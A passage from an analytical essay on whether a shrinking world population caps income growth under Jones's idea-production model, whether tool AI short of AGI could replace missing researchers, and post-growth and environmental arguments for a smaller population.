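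Continuing population decline puts a ceiling on income, but a small population alone does not. Suppose the population shrinks for 200 years, to about 1.1 billion, and then stabilizes. Income starts to climb again, without limit, and passes the old ceiling a century later. In the worked example, this takes a century no matter when the population stabilizes. Jones draws the same distinction between a low population and a falling one.

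A smaller population would still progress more slowly. A constant population of 800 million would need 1,000 years to make as much progress as 8 billion people make in 100. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* cites Eden and Kuruc, who similarly conclude that a world that stabilizes with fewer people would probably have lower income per person than one that stabilizes with more.

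Jones's model leaves out the loss of knowledge, which could make the effects of continuing population decline worse. A society that loses a fixed share of its knowledge each year, because skills die out or nobody maintains the records, needs some research just to replace what it loses. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) includes this loss in a model that has Jones's idea production function as a special case. With the numbers from the worked example, its equations imply that income per person would eventually fall by about a third of a percent a year, halving every two centuries, or at the rate of knowledge loss if that is slower. Jones mentions that civilizations have lost fundamental ideas before, but thinks modern ways of storing knowledge may prevent this from happening again.

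### Jones's trap

Jones finds that waiting until population decline becomes a problem before raising the birth rate can be fatal to a society, even one with a perfectly wise government.

In Jones's model, people choose how many children to have and divide their time between work and raising them. Parents value having descendants, but they don't take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. Jones chooses the model's parameters so that the population shrinks by 0.5% a year without intervention.

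Then Jones brings in a social planner, an imaginary ruler who sets the birth rate to maximize the welfare of a typical family across its generations. The planner does count the value of the children's ideas. What the planner chooses depends on a single quantity,

*x* = *A*<sup>β</sup>/*N*<sup>λ</sup>,

which Jones loosely calls knowledge per person. With α set to 1, the idea production function makes the growth rate of ideas equal to 1/*x*. An *x* of 100 means that ideas grow by 1% a year, and an *x* of 1,000 means 0.1%.

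While the population shrinks, *x* rises, because *A* goes up and *N* goes down. If the planner takes over while *x* is below about 1,020, the economy moves toward what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, where the population grows by 1.16% a year and income per person by 0.43%, forever. People there spend 46% of their time raising children, compared with the 12.5% they would choose for themselves. If the planner takes over after that, even the best available policy leads to the Empty Planet. The planner's preferred population growth turns negative at an *x* of around 1,600, when income can rise only another 31%.

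A planner in the trap could still order people to have more children, but no longer thinks it worthwhile. When there are few people and a huge stock of ideas, one more person's discoveries add almost nothing in proportion to that stock. The planner therefore values children only as much as their parents do, and chooses the same shrinking population that parents would.

Jones's equations can also be used to estimate when the point of no return would come, if it exists. If ideas grow by 1% a year today and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, *x* reaches 1,020 after about 240 years. The world would still have about 2.4 billion people then, with an average income twice today's.

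Whether the trap exists depends on several assumptions. The model's planner cares about descendants as much as ordinary parents do, and discounts the future by 1.1% a year, which is the model's death rate. A planner who gave the number of descendants only about 13% more weight than parents do, or who discounted the future by slightly less than 1% a year, would choose a growing population no matter how late it was. Longtermists and anyone else who thinks extra lives are valuable in themselves would presumably do at least one of these. The trap therefore applies to societies that want more people mainly for their ideas.

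The other important assumption is how much ideas contribute to growth. If they contribute more than Jones supposes, the deadline comes later, when growth is even slower. If they contribute much less, every path leads to the Empty Planet, however early the planner acts. Jones describes the results as a neglected possibility, not a forecast.

### Models in which growth survives

A shrinking population does not lead to stagnation in every growth model. In *The Effects of Negative Population Growth*, Sasaki and Hoshida (2016) use a model of research much like Jones's and also find that technological progress falls to zero. But income per person keeps growing in the model, because fewer and fewer people share the buildings and machines left by a larger past population. For example, if a town of 1,000 people has 1,000 tractors and loses half its people, the number of tractors per person rises from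 one to two.

Jones objects that Sasaki and Hoshida's result depends on the machines in their model never wearing out. If capital wears out faster than the population shrinks, capital per person settles at a constant level and stops contributing to growth. Jones puts population decline at perhaps 1% a year or less, and the rate at which capital wears out at 3–5% or more. To get Sasaki and Hoshida's result with ordinary machines, the population would have to shrink several times faster than Jones's estimate.

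Natural resources are a better candidate, since land and ore don't wear out. In *Effects of Exhaustible Resources and Declining Population on Economic Growth*, Sasaki and Mino (2021) find that income per person can keep growing in a model with exhaustible resources, whether the population is growing or shrinking. Jones had already questioned an earlier model of this kind by asking whether Robinson Crusoe would be fabulously rich if he had the whole Earth to himself. He probably wouldn't, because he could only farm so many fields and dig so many mines. If resources can't easily replace labor, income per person stays limited no matter how many resources each person has.

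Rising skills might also make up for a shrinking population. *Growth with human capital accumulation and declining population* (Sasaki, Hori and colleagues, 2025) models an economy in which people build up skills as well as machines, and income per person keeps growing along all four kinds of path that the model allows. Jones doubts that skills can grow without limit, because every generation starts from nothing. If each spends the same 16 years in school, each would have to come out more capable than the last, which data on education and earnings don't show.

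Rising research budgets might also sustain growth. In the model by Le Van and colleagues, research takes money as well as people. New ideas raise output, and higher output pays for more research. If this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, knowledge can keep growing in the model while the population shrinks. But in a simple version of the model, feedback that strong would make growth accelerate without limit if the population were constant. Growth in rich countries has instead been roughly steady or slowing while research budgets rose.

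Jones's result holds up fairly well as theory against these objections. Each way of avoiding it requires something that doesn't wear out or hit diminishing returns, and the candidates so far look doubtful. AI research labor might qualify, since a society can copy it at will, but none of these models tests that.

### What falling birth rates have done so far

*Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest recent challenge to this argument. It compared birth rates with later economic growth across countries and across regions of the United States, and found that places with fewer births became richer per worker. According to NBER's summary, *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), a country with one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 had about 26% higher output per working-age adult in 2020. Total output was no lower, even with fewer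 people to produce it.

Acemoglu and colleagues think this happens because employers who can't find enough young workers invest in labor-saving technology. Places with lower birth rates had more patents for automation and computing, and their productivity grew faster. This counts against the way Jones's model treats invention, because progress in the model depends only on the number of people and not on how much they need new machines.

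But the study doesn't test the Empty Planet result. The world's population more than tripled between 1950 and 2025, so a country with few births could adopt ideas from a growing number of people elsewhere. Comparing such a country with its neighbors shows whether it fell behind them, but not how they would all have fared with fewer inventors in the world.

Part of the study, however, suggests that a smaller population may by itself do harm. Military deaths in the Second World War were mostly among young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population without changing its age mix much. According to the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, countries with more military deaths later had higher output per person, and those with more civilian deaths had lower output. The benefit therefore seems to come from a shortage of young workers. If a population shrinks at a steady rate, its age mix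 eventually stops changing, and the push toward new technology might then fade.

*How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?* (Weil, 2026) simulates different birth rates while holding other things constant, and finds that low fertility would probably lower living standards only slightly, and only after a long adjustment. Bringing fertility back up to replacement would lower living standards for several decades, presumably because children cost money long before they earn any. A government that looked only a few decades ahead would therefore have no economic reason to raise the birth rate.

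### Could a much smaller population keep a modern economy running?

In Jones's model, a small population only makes progress more slowly. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears think it might also be fragile, and they make the case in their 2025 book *After the Spike* and in *With a Whimper*, a 2023 chapter addressed to longtermists. According to the chapter, humanity could shrink over a few centuries to a few hundred million people or even a few million. At that size it might no longer be able to sustain a complex economy, and a disaster that a larger population would survive could wipe it out.

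Part of their argument is Jones's. They write in the book, as quoted in Reason, that "a larger future is a future with more total innovators". They want the population to stabilize, which in Jones's model is enough to remove the ceiling on income.

Geruso and Spears also argue that a smaller population would allow less specialization. Nobody makes their own food, medicine, electricity and software. People become expert in one thing and trade for the rest, and the more people there are, the more narrowly each can specialize. Geruso and Spears grant that a much smaller economy might still make toasters. But it would certainly have fewer molecular biologists, and they doubt that it would produce anything like the mRNA vaccines.

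Specialization depends on the size of the market, as economists have recognized since Adam Smith, but nobody knows how small a market can get before an advanced industry becomes impossible. We can't infer it from small rich countries, because no society of a few million has ever kept up modern technology on its own. Denmark, with about six million people, has an excellent pharmaceutical industry but buys its chips, aircraft and most of its machinery from a world economy of eight billion people.

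Some small isolated societies have lost technology. Jones mentions Tasmania, where people's stock of technology declined over thousands of years, and nearby Flinders Island, whose small population died out. But these people had no writing. The economist Michael Kremer, Jones's source for both cases, thought such losses probably mattered little for the world as a whole.

A smaller market also gives companies less reason to invent. In an article based on the book, Geruso and Spears cite a study of drug development as the American baby boomers reached middle age. It found that a 1% larger market for a type of drug led to 4% more new drugs of that type. This is good evidence that inventors follow demand, but the study compared types of drug with one another, and companies may have just moved researchers from one type to another. If the same relationship held for the whole world, halving the number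 of customers would cut the number of new drugs by about 94%, which seems far too much.

The argument about vulnerability starts from fixed costs, such as the cost of deflecting an asteroid, which is the same for ten million people as for ten billion. If income per person is the same in both populations, a 0.1% tax on the ten billion raises twice as much as a 50% tax on the ten million. A smaller population also has less margin for losses. A plague that killed 99.9% of people would leave 8 million survivors out of 8 billion, but only 10,000 out of 10 million.

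The arithmetic is sound, and it shows that a large population can survive some threats that a small one can't. It shows less about how soon the danger would begin. As a marker, Geruso and Spears use the year in which annual births fall below 10 million, which would be about 2445 if fertility worldwide settled at 1.66, the US rate in 2020. They call the number arbitrary and only "imagine" that the economy might then face constraints. Because people live for 80 years or more, a world with 10 million births a year would still have about a billion people. The population was roughly that size in 1800, when Britain was already industrializing, and far more of the future billion would be educated. At the same fertility rate, the population would take another six or seven centuries to fall to ten million people.

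They also say only that a small population "might" fail, and that robots or other minds could one day do the work that people do now. But they argue that no one should count on this happening before the number of scientists has collapsed. This warning is reasonable, although people would have centuries to develop such substitutes or decide to have more children.

The fixed-cost argument also covers only threats that don't depend on the size of the population, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Geruso and Spears explicitly set aside those that do, which include many of the dangers MacAskill considers most serious. A world of ten million people would have fewer experts who could make a vaccine, but also fewer who could engineer a pathogen.

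## The reply that narrow AI can replace the missing researchers

The Empty Planet result assumes that people do all the research. Several opponents of superintelligence think that less capable AI tools can change this. If each remaining researcher gets much more done, a civilization can shrink and still keep making discoveries. Few of these opponents mean narrow AI in the strict sense, since most would also allow general systems as long as people stay in charge.

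### What the proponents expect from tools

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping short of AGI. Some AI systems already outperform people at one kind of task, such as scientific prediction or playing games. Aguirre would give more tools like these to existing scientists, because "we don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist – we have those!" Aguirre calls the delay in curing diseases "a real cost", but argues that even the best cures would be of little use if unstable AI development led to a global war.

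Aguirre's tools aren't all narrow. They include "oracles", which are smart and general but only answer questions, and composites, which combine many components that people can monitor individually. No component would be close to AGI, although the whole might be very general and very capable. Anything that acts by itself would need a guarantee, meaning a number for the chance of failure and a reason to believe it. Ideally the reason would be a mathematical proof, such as a proof that a person can always shut the system down.

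Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the president of FLI, makes much the same case in public talks. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quotes him promising "an amazingly inspiring future with tool AI" and calling AGI "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), he argued that drug discovery and materials science need only systems with one or two of the three properties that Aguirre would never combine. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

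Aguirre and Tegmark mainly promise that today's scientists will get more done, which is plausible. But the claim that "we have those" is true of a world with millions of scientists, and it becomes a little less true every year if the population shrinks by 1% a year.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, expects AI to do far more of the research itself. In slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler describes research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019), the book-length version, proposes automating them as services, each of which does a bounded job on request and then stops. In Drexler's example, a very good translation system might need to know more psychology, history and chemistry than any person, but its job is still to turn one text into another, and it has no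 reason to pursue any other goal.

One of the services would develop new services, so AI would speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself. People would closely guide product development, because someone has to decide what a product is for, but basic research could move quickly with relatively little human guidance. In Drexler's account, science doesn't need a superintelligent agent, though he does expect the services to reach "superintelligent-level" performance.

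The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, turned the idea into a scenario called the Tool AI Pathway. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it after interviewing experts, Aguirre among them. Their launch post on the EA Forum describes a future in which powerful, controllable systems with limited agency deliver many of the benefits people usually associate with AGI. A commenter quoted the scenario as reporting that nearly every expert preferred this future "at least for the near term". One of the project's authors replied that the experts saw it as "mostly interim" and might have reacted very differently if asked about locking it in forever.

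### How much the tools would have to improve

Jones's equations can show how much help a shrinking population would need. The numbers that follow are not Jones's own. They come from adding an AI factor *M* to the idea production function, so that each person does the research of *M* people without AI:

*Ȧ*/*A* = α(*MN*)<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

Suppose first that AI raises *M* once and then stops improving. The ceiling becomes

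*A*\*/*A*<sub>0</sub> = (1 + *M*<sup>λ</sup>β*g*/λη)<sup>1/β</sup>,

where *g* is the growth rate of ideas before the gain. In the worked example (λ = 1, β = 3, with growth and population decline both at 1% a year), a tenfold gain has the same effect as moving ten times as many people into research: the ceiling rises from 1.6 to 3.1 times today's income. A thousandfold gain raises it only to 14 times, because the ceiling rises roughly with the cube root of *M*.

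With a tenfold gain, growth would jump to 10% a year and income would double in 27 years, which would look like a great success to the people living through it. But about half of all the growth that would ever happen would come in the first 30 years.

Now suppose that *M* keeps growing, at a rate of *m* a year. The effective research workforce *MN* then changes at the rate *m* − η. If *m* is less than η, the workforce still shrinks and there is still a ceiling. If *m* equals η, AI exactly replaces the missing people, and income follows the same path as with a constant population. If *m* is greater than η, growth eventually settles at λ(*m* − η)/β a year. To keep growth at today's rate *g*, the tools therefore have to improve at the rate

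*m* = η + β*g*/λ = 1% + 3% = 4% a year.

| Yearly growth in *M* | Income per person in the worked example |
|---|---|
| 0% | levels off at 1.6 times today's |
| 0.5% | levels off at 1.9 times today's |
| 0.9% | levels off at 3.1 times today's |
| 1% | rises without limit, but ever more slowly |
| 2% | growth settles at about 0.3% a year |
| 4% | growth stays at 1% a year |

Only one of the four percentage points makes up for the shrinking population. The other three make up for ideas getting harder to find, so a civilization with a constant population would need them too.

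An improvement of 4% a year is slow by the standards of computing, but it has to continue. *M* would have to double every 17 years, growing by a factor of 55 in one century and about 3,000 in two. After five centuries there would be 54 million people, and each would have to do as much research as 485 million people.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango 2026) models an economy in which better AI makes people richer, which modestly raises fertility. AI tools might therefore reduce η a little as well as raise *M*.

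This requirement is hard to reconcile with Aguirre's case for safety. In the essay, last revised in March 2025, Aguirre says tools are probably manageable "at least as long as they stay comparable in power and capability" to the most advanced systems of that time. Tools that stay near that level can provide a large one-time gain, but continued growth requires *M* to keep rising for as long as the population falls.

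### The tasks that still need people

The AI factor also implicitly assumes that AI helps equally with every part of research. Suppose instead that AI does nine tenths of the work instantly and for free, but can't help with the rest. Researchers then spend all their time on the last tenth and finish ten times as many projects. The bottleneck objection is that *M* can never exceed 10 in this case, however good the AI becomes at its nine tenths.

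Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, divides innovation into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing a test, and running it. Oettl still considers human judgment central. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the same point with an example from mathematics. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person must decide which matrix to invert, or which hypothesis to test.

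How much such tasks hold back the rest depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*, ε. When ε is zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in a bicycle factory. When it is between zero and one, extra wheels help a little, but even infinitely many can't make up for a shortage of frames. When it is one, enough of any task can make up for a shortage of another.

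Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume an elasticity below one and call the scarce tasks "weak links". If people must do a share *s* of the tasks, and AI does unlimited amounts of the rest, their production function gives a maximum of

*M*<sub>max</sub> = *s*<sup>−1/(1−ε)</sup>.

Putting this maximum into the worked example gives the highest income a shrinking civilization could ever reach:

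| Share of research tasks that need people | Income ceiling if ε = 0 | Income ceiling if ε = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times today's | 2.4 times today's |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 6.7 times |
| 1% | 6.7 times | 31 times |
| 0.1% | 14 times | 144 times |

So as long as a fixed share of the work needs people, even very powerful tools only raise the ceiling. Removing the ceiling requires that the human share keep falling or that people keep getting better at their part. With an elasticity of zero, growth of 1% a year would require the human share to halve every 17 years.

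Some of these ceilings are very high, and nobody knows which row is right. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, but that estimate is for the economy in general, not for research. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that the answer varies by field, because it depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. All three may be very different for cancer drugs and for software.

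Research can also be limited by things other than a shortage of researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill co-wrote, predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. A five-year clinical trial takes five years whatever the size of the population, and superintelligence might not shorten it much either. The birth rate affects the pace of science only through tasks that take up people's time.

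### What past automation suggests

In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones included bottlenecks in a model of AI and growth. As Jones and Tonetti summarize it, growth can explode if AI fully automates both production and research, but if it doesn't, the remaining tasks may hold growth back.

Jones and Tonetti add measurements from American industry. In their model, a person or a machine can do each task, and a firm switches to the machine when the machine becomes cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so all of the gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves faster than the person. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people.

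They then estimate that productivity growth in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023 would have been 87% lower if no further tasks had passed to machines after 1950, while the machines already in use improved as they did. Most of the benefit of automation came from using machines for more tasks rather than from better machines for the same ones.

They also estimate that since 1950, people's average improvement at their tasks, plus every other source of productivity growth except better machines and automation, adds up to about −0.1% a year. In the worked example, people would have to improve at the remaining research tasks by more than 1% a year just to outpace the population decline. This precedent is not encouraging, though research may differ from private business as a whole.

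Jones and Tonetti's measurements are rough, and they describe all their numbers as preliminary. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research to find out which tasks industry had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". Their forecasts also vary widely. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

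Other writers think even the fast forecast is too slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti imagine, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. This offers little reassurance to a tool-only civilization, because the critics expect the last human tasks to disappear quickly, and those may be the tasks it has decided to keep for humans.

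### Can more automation slow science down?

In a model published in October 2026, this can happen for a reason unrelated to a shortage of people. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) treats invention as combining two existing ideas. Combining ideas from distant fields fails more often but gives bigger advances when it works. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until the next invention displaces its own.

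AI has two opposite effects on how ambitious firms' research is. It makes it easier to combine distant ideas, which encourages ambitious projects. It also helps competitors, so a firm's monopoly on each innovation ends sooner and big, risky projects pay less. Under some conditions, the first effect is stronger while AI does a small share of the research tasks, but the second becomes stronger once that share passes a threshold, and firms then retreat to small, safe improvements.

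That doesn't always slow progress. Small inventions may arrive so often that knowledge grows faster than before, and growth falls only if firms become cautious quickly enough. If growth did fall, the cause would be the rewards firms face. A government could change those with prizes or public funding for ambitious work more easily than it could fix a shortage of people.

Bazzichi and colleagues also assume an elasticity of exactly one in research, so their model has no weak links. Tool proponents need this assumption. In the worked example, where AI does half the tasks forever, it allows growth to continue at 1% a year if the total amount of AI work grows by 7% a year, even as the number of human researchers shrinks. A fixed set of tools would then be enough if people could keep adding computers.

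### If machines do all of the research

With full automation, the number of AI researchers replaces population in the idea production function. In the worked example, increasing that number by 3% a year would sustain 1% growth, whatever happened to the birth rate. A country of 54 million people could have as many AI researchers as a country of a billion if it had as many computers.

The number of machines can also grow much faster than the number of people. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy, investment buys computing power, which lets AI perform a larger share of tasks and supplies more "digital workers" for the tasks AI can already do. Their output pays for further investment, although the model allows for limits such as energy.

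*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and that AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labor. It forecasts a century of technological progress in less than ten years if AI can substitute for researchers. Even if these forecasts are far too high, such AI would still end the shortage of researchers, because research effort needs to grow by only a few percent a year.

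### Where tools end

A tool-only civilization may have forbidden this solution. To replace researchers entirely, an AI has to choose problems, connect distant fields, carry out projects for months and judge the results. That takes high intelligence, generality and autonomy together, the combination Aguirre wants to keep behind the Gates. Such a system could also do AI research, including work on its own successor. AI weak enough to count as a tool may therefore leave the ceiling in place.

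Read literally, a ban on superintelligence would still allow AI to replace the missing researchers. An AI researcher that is only as good as a human one doesn't far outperform humans at anything, so the ban wouldn't cover it. But a million copies, working day and night and sharing everything they learn, might well outperform any human institution. Regulators would have to decide whether to judge each copy separately or all of them together.

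The dilemma is sharpest on the narrow-only reading, because humans would always have to do some of the work. Drexler would reply that narrow services could cover the whole range of tasks, and Aguirre's composites are a similar idea. Whether that is legal depends on how the law defines a system. The Sanders–Casar bill's broad definition would presumably include a composite good enough to replace researchers.

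Narrow tools can also be dangerous. Charles Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring forward its dangers, because breaking one link can break a whole chain. Software that is superhuman only at programming could help someone hack a virology lab.

On the frozen reading, society keeps general models, but the range of tasks they can do stays roughly where it was at the freeze. This resembles Jones and Tonetti's experiment of stopping automation in 1950, but is worse in one respect, because the machines there kept improving. The reply is that, as Aguirre writes, people have "only scratched the surface" of what existing models can do. Finding all the research tasks that the frozen models can handle could take decades, and *M* would rise in the meantime. A freeze on AI also wouldn't stop engineers from building better laboratory robots and instruments. Still, unless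 the elasticity is close to one, these gains would mostly delay the ceiling rather than remove it.

AI directed by people could do most of the research. If every researcher directed 1,000 AI researchers as good as themselves, *M* would be about 1,000 and the ceiling on income would be 14 times today's level. But Aguirre's rule keeps people "deeply and centrally involved" and reserves important decisions for them, which makes them a weak link required by law. To escape the ceiling, each person would have to direct ever more work, until their approval became a formality because they could not read everything they approved.

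Better methods of checking could delay that point. Web Summit describes research by Tegmark in which AI writes both a program and a formal proof that the program meets a person's specification, with a success rate of 96%. The person has to state what the program should do but doesn't have to read the code. This works well where a proof can settle the matter, but it helps much less in deciding which disease to study or whether a surprising result is real.

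Drexler rejects the dilemma's premise that very capable AI must eventually stop being a tool. On this view, the danger comes from agents with open-ended goals, and a set of bounded services can reach any level of capability without becoming one. Oversight can happen outside the core of basic research, so it needn't slow that research down. If this is right, a civilization could automate nearly all its research and still be in control.

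But a civilization with services that together outperform humans at nearly everything would have superintelligence in all but structure, and a prohibition that lasts until scientists agree on safety would presumably cover those services. Drexler also became less confident that people would stop at services. In a 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler still saw no compelling value in building general agents, but conceded that large language models had made them easier to build than expected and thought that people would probably build them anyway.

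The remaining reply is that humanity would rely on tools only for a limited time. The experts whom Petrini and Erkers interviewed mostly meant this, and so does Aguirre, who sees an asymmetry in favor of waiting. If AGI has an enormous benefit that tools can't provide, humanity can get that benefit later, once someone has shown how to build AGI safely, and "almost everyone" will still enjoy it. The exceptions are the people who die before then of diseases that faster research would have cured.

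If the ban is temporary, the next century matters more than a distant ceiling. In the worked example, a one-time tenfold gain from AI, with no further improvement, would raise income per person to 2.7 times today's level after a hundred years, compared with 1.4 times without AI. There would still be 2.9 billion people, and they could reconsider whether to build anything beyond narrow AI.

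## The view that a smaller or non-growing civilization has not failed

Aguirre and Drexler treat a shortage of researchers as a problem and offer AI tools as the solution. Other writers doubt the problem is so serious, because they think a civilization can do well after its economy stops growing, or while its population shrinks for a few centuries. Most of them weren't writing about superintelligence, but if they are right, a tool-only civilization gives up much less than its critics suppose.

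### Mill's stationary state

Early economists expected and dreaded an eventual *stationary state*, in which capital and population would stop growing. Adam Smith assumed that most people would live poorly in it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, thought it would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition". Mill disliked a society in which everyone struggles to get ahead, and preferred one where "no one is poor, no one desires to be richer". He thought the most advanced countries needed better distribution of wealth more than higher production, and suggested limiting how much anyone could inherit.

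Mill expected culture and morals to keep improving and inventors to keep inventing, but he thought people would take the gains as shorter hours. This isn't stagnation in the sense of a lasting halt to technology. In the worked example from Jones's model, income per person levels off at 1.6 times today's. A society content with today's income could instead cut a 40-hour week to about 25 hours, if its researchers kept working full time.

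Mill also wanted the population to stay level, because he valued solitude and wild land. He hoped that prudence and public opinion would hold each generation to the size of the last. But he was worried about too many births, so he did not defend a population that keeps shrinking. He also conceded that a country must not fall far behind its neighbors if it wants to stay independent. This would be a problem for a tool-only civilization if only some countries had joined it.

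### Post-growth economics and AI

Post-growth economists are Mill's nearest modern successors. They reject GDP growth as a goal for wealthy countries. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists three of their reasons: economic activity uses energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in wealthy countries has been slowing anyway. Economists dispute the second reason because richer people tend to report being more satisfied with their lives, although each extra dollar adds less. If the second reason is right, even the Empty Planet would be fairly pleasant, because income there is higher than today's.

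O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI built in an economy devoted to endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. They would replace optimizing with *satisficing*, which means meeting several needs well enough without pushing any one goal to the extreme. Their guide is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram in which the inner ring marks what people need and the outer ring marks what the planet can sustain. They also propose caps on the energy or computation that AI may use, because people may otherwise respond to more efficient systems by using them more.

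They prefer specialized tools to agents that make decisions for people. One model is the "scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without acting on it. This preference gives a civilization a reason besides fear of extinction to stop at tools, which extend what people can do instead of taking over from them as agents do. Communities would decide democratically how much is enough, which the paper calls "collective self-limitation".

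But O'Neill and colleagues think AGI could be useful in a post-growth economy by working out how to meet everyone's needs with few resources, while citizens voted on the options. Their safety argument is incomplete, because if nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goal its builders intend, giving it the goal of "enough for everyone" is no easier than giving it the goal of growth. Their point about competition is more convincing, since companies that aren't racing one another for profit have more time to work on safety.

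### Groups that welcome fewer people

Some population advocacy groups go further than Mill and look forward to a smaller population. In *Population collapse?*, written for one such group, Population Connection, Nater (2025) says that if fertility worldwide settled at 1.66 births per woman, the population would fall to about two billion by 2400, a level last seen around 1930. Nater calls this "a very positive development" because several estimates of a sustainable population are in that range, assuming that everyone lives decently but consumes much less than today's average American. Nater does not fear the decline because it would come from people freely choosing smaller families.

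Three claims tend to run together in these arguments, and each needs a different ethical view.

- **People can live well without growth.** To conclude that a plateau is no disaster, one also has to believe that what matters is everyone having enough, and not as much as possible. The lost-potential argument has little force for someone who believes this.
- **A smaller population eases pressure on the environment.** This is a factual claim, and on almost any ethical view it counts in favor of fewer people. But to conclude that fewer people would be better overall, one has to weigh the benefit against whatever value the missing lives would have had.
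- **People who are never born lose nothing.** This requires a person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, each missing good life is a loss.

Someone who holds the total view can accept the first two claims, and might even prefer a small population if it lasted longer. A population of two billion that lasts 100,000 years would live twenty times as many years in total as a population of ten billion that lasts 1,000 years.

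### Climate change and the timing of decline

Against the environmental claim, Spears and Geruso, in *After the Spike*, answer that depopulation is not the solution that climate change urgently needs. The main reason is timing, and Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues (2025), in *Is Less Really More?*, show why with a simple formula for all the carbon dioxide that humanity will ever emit:

*E*<sub>total</sub> = *E*<sub>past</sub> + *E*<sub>0</sub>/(*d* − *g*)

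Here *E*<sub>0</sub> is this year's emissions, *d* is the yearly rate at which emissions per person fall, and *g* is the population growth rate, which is negative if the population shrinks. Past emissions equal roughly 50 years' worth at today's rate. If emissions per person fall by 1.8% a year and the population shrinks by 0.2% a year, future emissions add another 1/0.02 = 50 years' worth, for a total of 100. With a constant population, future emissions add about 56 years' worth, for a total of 106. The shrinking population avoids only about 5% of that total.

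Budolfson and colleagues also ran a full climate and economic model. In one scenario, fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In the other, fertility in every country below replacement rises to replacement immediately, and the world population eventually levels off at about 13.5 billion. By 2200, the second scenario has over six billion more people, but warming is 4.25°C, compared with 4.17°C in the first. The populations differ by less than 10% until 2080, and by the time the gap is large, each person emits much less. In a worst case, where emissions stay high for much longer, the larger population adds 0.47°C to nearly 6°C of warming.

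The result depends on emissions per person continuing to fall. If they fell by only 0.5% a year, the formula implies that a constant population would emit about 30% more in total than a shrinking one, though the world would be in serious trouble in both cases.

Population Matters' *After the Spike*, the campaign group's reply to the book, cites a finding by the UN's climate panel that growth in population and in GDP per person were the strongest drivers of fossil-fuel emissions in the last decade. Both sides can be right, because past population growth raised emissions a great deal, but most of the people whom a higher birth rate would add will live after emissions per person have fallen. Nater grants that population changes slowly but still wants to reduce it alongside other measures. On these figures, reducing it would help the climate, but only very slightly.

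### Resources and wildlife

A smaller population would also leave more land, ore and fish for each person. *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated* (Kuruc, 2026) estimates the size of this benefit from the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources. If farmland were so scarce that people nearly starved, they would spend almost everything on food, and landowners would end up with most of the income. Over the last 50 years, resource owners have received only 2.5–7.5% of world income. From this, Kuruc estimates that a population 1% smaller would make each person about 0.05% richer. At that rate, halving the population would raise income per person by 3.5%.

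This method counts only what people pay for, which leaves out wild species and most of the solitude that Mill valued. The environmental case for fewer people is therefore stronger for wildlife than for the climate. Farms and cities could take up land for many centuries, so a population decline that starts in 2080 would still matter. Nater adds that the loss of species has no cheap technical fix, unlike problems such as acid rain.

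Kuruc replies that rules matter more than population size. Tiny bands of early humans probably hunted many large mammals to extinction, while some very populous countries have cleaned up their air. An aging electorate might also care less about the distant future. Kuruc calls this reasoning speculative and concedes that a smaller population may accept some rules more easily, since each person would get a larger share of, for example, a fixed catch of fish.

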